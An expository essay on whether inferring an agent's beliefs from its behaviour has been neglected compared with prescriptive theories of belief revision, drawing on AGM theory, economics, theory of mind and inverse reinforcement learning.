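These moves match conditionalization in Sondik's problem. After output 2, the hidden state will be 1 with probability 0.5 if it was 1 before, and with probability 0.4 if it was 2, so the machine's credence in state 1 before the input should be 0.45. Input 1 has probability 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2, so after input 1 the credence should be 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

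The conditions require the system's beliefs to be consistent but place no requirement on its real surroundings. The hidden states and rewards need to exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes a reward. If the machine receives an input that the ascribed model treats as impossible, the update condition doesn't restrict what the machine does next. However, updating must be exact, so the definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayesian inference, as Biehl and Virgo acknowledge.

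The update condition is easy to satisfy on its own. If the observer assumes there is only one hidden state, any machine satisfies it, because there is nothing to learn. The condition on outputs requires internal states with the same belief to produce the same output, so it excludes this interpretation for any machine whose output varies with its internal state.

Even when both conditions hold, an observer may be unable to determine the agent's beliefs. Suppose a machine plays the door game and stores only a count, adding one when a hearing points to A and subtracting one when it points to B. After each hearing it names the door it would open, but only if the count favours that door by at least two. An observer can map a count of two to Carol's credence of 0.97 in A or to Ruth's of 0.84. Each hearing then multiplies the machine's odds on the door it points to by 5.7 under Carol's mapping or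 2.3 under Ruth's, as conditionalization requires, and the machine's reports are the best ones given the same person's losses. So even an observer who knows exactly how the machine works can't tell how much it trusts what it hears.

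## Why inference from behaviour is said to have received less attention

Researchers who study the observer's question sometimes remark that it has had less attention than the prescriptive one. Brafman and Tennenholtz came close to saying so in 1995. They warned readers not to confuse their own problem, how to model an agent's changing beliefs from outside, with the question of how an agent should change its beliefs. They said the second question "has received much attention" and cited six works on it, including the paper that introduced the AGM theory, but they didn't say how much attention their own problem had received.

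Nittka wrote in a thesis that the third-person perspective on belief revision "has received much less attention so far", although it is equally important because agents have to interact with one another. The thesis appeared online in 2017, but "so far" means up to 2007, when Nittka submitted it. In 2008 Nittka and Booth wrote that they knew of no work on how an observed agent's beliefs develop that matched their setting. That setting is narrow because the world stays the same, the agent is sincere, and the observer knows which revision rule the agent follows.

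In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023), Matt MacDermott draws a similar distinction within agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are and how they reason. MacDermott thinks normative and descriptive work are becoming separate bodies of research, but doesn't say that either is neglected.

These remarks are weak evidence by themselves. The people who made them were working on the observer's question and had a reason to present it as open, and none of them gave a count of publications. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that a bibliography from 1980 already listed about 250 papers related to belief revision as a whole. A similar list for the observer's question would be hard to compile, because different fields call it plan recognition, revealed preference, theory of mind or inverse reinforcement learning.

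### Explanations in the researchers' own work

Brafman and Tennenholtz say that much research on belief change starts from the idea that programs work better with a lot of knowledge, and examines how to represent and update it. These researchers often assume, without saying so, that the designers will supply the knowledge, at least at first. A designer who has written a program's beliefs into it doesn't need to infer them. Brafman and Tennenholtz were interested in an agent that learns about other agents mainly by watching them. They don't say outright that this assumption about designers explains why the prescriptive question got more attention, but their remarks suggest it.

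The explanation fits the programs of the time. From the late 1970s, truth maintenance systems recorded which beliefs supported which, so that a program could withdraw a conclusion that had lost its support. Anyone could look up what such a program believed. The explanation is less convincing for the AGM theory, which did not begin as a way of designing programs. Two of its three founders, Alchourrón and Makinson, had written about the logic of regulations in 1981. Designers also can't look up the beliefs of people, or of programs that someone else wrote.

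Many designers no longer know what their own programs believe. Almeida and Casals point out that neural networks encode beliefs in their weights, so researchers need new ways to identify and extract those beliefs. If designers' knowledge of their programs was once a reason to ignore the observer's question, that reason should be weaker now.

Another difference between the two problems, according to Nittka and Booth, is that many approaches to belief revision take the agent's initial state as given and give little or no account of cases where it is unknown. An example that Almeida and Casals adapt from a textbook shows how much this simplifies the problem. A woman believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. She concludes that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that it is in Brazil.

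A prescriptive theorist who is told that the agent is least attached to her belief that the men are compatriots can say that she should give up that belief and keep the other two. An observer hears only that she no longer thinks they are compatriots. She may have been least attached to that belief, she may follow a rule of giving up whatever she learned most recently, or she may have doubted it all along. The observer has to use this one response to work out her starting beliefs, how firmly she held each one, and her rule for revising them.

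The observer's problem is harder in this respect, which makes this the best supported of the explanations. But difficulty doesn't always deter researchers. In 1926 Ramsey set out to measure credences and utilities together, knowing neither in advance. Prescriptive theorists also face part of the observer's problem. According to Almeida and Casals, the AGM theory requires a ranking of beliefs by how readily the agent would give them up, but offers little guidance on inferring one from users or logs. Anyone applying the theory to a real person's beliefs has to find that ranking.

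MacDermott suggests that the ideal agent may be much easier to understand than the agents that exist, and that understanding it might provide most of the insight. MacDermott gives this as a reason for doing normative work and doesn't use it to explain any neglect. On this account, researchers in the normative branch are looking for a version of AIXI that could exist inside the world. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every possible model of its environment in full detail, which no computer could do. Researchers in the descriptive branch want to identify a system's goals and its model of the world, if it has any, from a physical description such as the weights of a neural network or a model of a squirrel's cells, so they can use more than behaviour.

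The ideal is simpler in one way, because conditionalization is a single rule for every ideal agent, whereas an observer of real people may have to allow for different biases in each one. But a commenter on the essay, DragonGod, expected descriptive work to be more tractable for designing systems that work in the real world, and suspected that theories built without data would mostly fail to describe real systems. MacDermott also reports that hopes of building a safe AI by hand from a theory of the ideal agent have faded because practical AI systems have improved so quickly.

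Another commenter linked to a paper which argues that building an agent requires understanding only that agent, whereas predicting agents in general requires understanding all of them. MacDermott doubts that prediction is just a harder version of the same task. Writing a perfect chess program is different from summarising how some other program plays, which a person could attempt without knowing the rules. The comparison also suggests that a theory of ideal agents is of limited use to an observer, since knowing the perfect move helps predict a program only if it plays well.

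### Explanations that have to be reconstructed

Researchers may have avoided the observer's question because it has too many answers. None of these authors says so, but their results make the idea plausible. Nittka and Booth found that any record with one explanation has infinitely many. They concluded that an observer can safely infer hardly anything, even under their strict assumptions, because it is virtually impossible to find the agent's true initial state. That could discourage people from entering the field. Yet computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and they carried on by adding assumptions.

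The cost of the calculation is a poorer explanation. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that their algorithm takes time at most proportional to

i² × m × c

where i is the number of possible initial worlds, m is the number of local states the agent could reach, and c is the cost of finding the most general belief for one local state. With 3 initial worlds and 50 local states, i² × m is 450. Doubling both numbers raises it to 3,600, which is eight times as much. That is moderate growth, although c may itself be large.

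AGM revision is generally much harder to compute than the observer's problem. Almeida and Casals describe it as co-NP-complete, which means roughly that every known method can take impractically long on large problems in the worst case. Researchers were publishing such results by 1992, and they responded by looking for approximations and restricted cases. If they kept working on the prescriptive question despite this difficulty, computational difficulty is unlikely to have kept them from the observer's question.

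Some scientists may have ignored the observer's question because they rejected talk of mental states. Dietrich and List quote the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who thought linguists would have to show that a speaker has no "ideas" and that the noise is enough. In psychology and linguistics, behaviourism gave way to theories about mental processes, especially after Noam Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner in 1959. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, define this as the ability to infer and interpret others' beliefs, desires and intentions. Premack and Woodruff asked their question after behaviourism had begun to decline, which fits the explanation, at least in psychology.

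The explanation that appeals to behaviourism doesn't fit economics, where behaviourism lasted longer. Behaviourist economists went on deriving utilities from choices and denied only that the utilities described anything in the mind. Behaviourism also can't explain what happened in belief revision, where researchers talked freely about beliefs. Almeida and Casals say that Newell's account of the knowledge level strongly influenced these researchers. The researchers took from Newell the idea of describing beliefs without regard to how a machine stores them, and used it mainly to say how beliefs ought to change.

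Finally, descriptive theories may look like mere applications of prescriptive ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent chooses rationally, Nittka and Booth assume a particular revision rule, and the food-truck model assumes that the student conditionalizes. A theorist might think the interesting work is over once the rule is settled. There is no direct evidence that anyone thought less of the observer's question for this reason, but the dates suggest that some work on it had to wait for a suitable rule.

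According to *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), the original AGM theory dealt only with the result of a single change. It did not cover what happened to the rest of the agent's epistemic state, including how the agent would respond to the next piece of news. Nittka and Booth needed a rule that covered a series of messages and allowed the agent to reject some of them. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published postulates for repeated revision in 1997, and Booth presented the framework that he and Nittka later used at a workshop in 2002. Their first joint paper on reconstructing an agent's beliefs appeared in 2005, twenty years after the AGM theory.

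By 1995, Brafman and Tennenholtz had results about ascribing belief change that didn't require the agent to follow any of the published revision rules. Decision theory came closer to starting with inference. In his 1926 essay, Ramsey first described how to measure credences, and then argued from that account that the laws of probability are laws of consistency. Because he derived this norm from his method of measurement, the method can hardly have looked like an application of the norm.

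### Testing the claim field by field

Nittka was writing about belief revision, and the claim can't simply be extended to other fields, where work on the observer's question began at different times and observers start from different information.

| Field | What the observer usually knows | What the observer infers | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | news the agent received and some of its responses | earlier and later beliefs | Booth and Nittka, 2005 |
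| Economics | choices | preferences, sometimes credences | Samuelson, 1938 |
| Cognitive science | what someone saw or did | beliefs and desires | Premack and Woodruff, 1978 |
| Machine learning | the environment and the agent's acts | rewards | Ng and Russell, 2000 |

The claim still seems to be true of belief revision. In 2023 *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* introduced the subject with postulates that arguably any intelligent agent should follow. In 2026 Almeida and Casals listed inferring an agent's ranking of beliefs among the field's persistent problems, and said that methods of finding out people's rankings remain largely ad hoc. However, they concentrate on how to implement AGM-style revision in programs rather than survey the whole field, so one would expect them to say more about building agents than about observing them. The observer's question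 has not been entirely ignored. Liberatore's tests for revision rules date from 2015, and Almeida and Casals cite a 2022 toolkit by Hunter and Boyarinov for learning how an agent revises its beliefs.

Logicians in neighbouring fields have written a good deal about other agents' beliefs. Much of this work concerns the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether children can attribute false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Slides by Bolander (2016) list programs and formal models that handle such tasks, the earliest from 2000. Dissing and Bolander (2020) built a reasoning system that lets a humanoid robot pass a wide range of these tasks with people. The robot uses dynamic epistemic logic, a logic for how knowledge and beliefs change when agents witness events,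 and can also reason about what one person believes about another's beliefs.

The robot takes a third-person perspective, but it mostly reasons in the opposite direction from Tom's sister. It sees what Sally saw, works out what she must believe, and can then predict what she will do. Tom's sister started from his responses and worked back to the beliefs behind them. Nittka and Booth similarly say that when an agent's initial state is unknown, researchers can often use logics for modelling agents' beliefs to test a hypothesis about that state, but not to generate hypotheses systematically. Belief revision researchers have neglected inference from behaviour back to beliefs more than they have neglected other agents' beliefs in general.

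Cognitive science has studied the attribution of beliefs extensively. Kaltefleiter cites numerous studies and a meta-analysis showing that children begin to attribute false beliefs correctly between the ages of three and five. Children understand desires, perception and knowledge earlier, but Kaltefleiter says these have received considerably less attention in research on theory of mind. Many of the belief studies use tasks like Sally's, which tell the child what Sally saw and ask the child to predict what she will do. The experiments with mazes and food trucks are closer to the observer's question, because participants had to infer goals from the path someone took, and in the food-truck experiment beliefs as well.

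The claim that inference from behaviour has received less attention was never true of economics, at least for preferences. According to Dietrich and List, economists usually explain people's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and preferences to them, even if only on an "as if" basis, and showing that rational people with those beliefs and preferences would act as observed. In their example, Franz leaves his office and goes to Starbucks for a cappuccino. An economist can explain this by saying that he wanted coffee and believed there was some at Starbucks but none in the office. The explanation doesn't cover how Franz came to hold his belief or how he would revise it if he found the shop closed.

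The general claim that inference from behaviour is neglected is now out of date for machine learning. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote in 1995, before Ng and Russell published their algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. By 2023 there was enough research for Mao and colleagues to review work on beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They report growing interest, and their main complaint is that the field has no standard tests, which makes systems hard to compare.

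One of the tests in the review is a version of the Sally-Anne task for ToMnet, a network that learned to predict agents in a grid world. An agent that prefers blue objects has to visit another place first, and while it is on the way, the experimenters move the blue object. The network must predict whether the agent will go to the object's old position or its new one. Other researchers have used stories, pictures or locked doors instead, so a high score on one test may be weak evidence of how well a system would do on another. The review doesn't show that inferring what an agent believes and wants gets as much attention as reinforcement learning. Even if interest is growing, the gap may still be large.

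The claim is easiest to defend when limited to how observed agents change their beliefs. Even researchers who infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour often take the rule for changing them from prescriptive theory, as in the food-truck model. People may do some of this reasoning about others without being asked to. In online experiments by Fogd, adults estimated how likely events were, both from their own perspective and from someone else's. The results suggest that they spontaneously kept track of what the other person could have deduced, as well as what that person had seen. Another of Fogd's studies found no strong evidence that people also spontaneously represent the alternatives another person may be considering.
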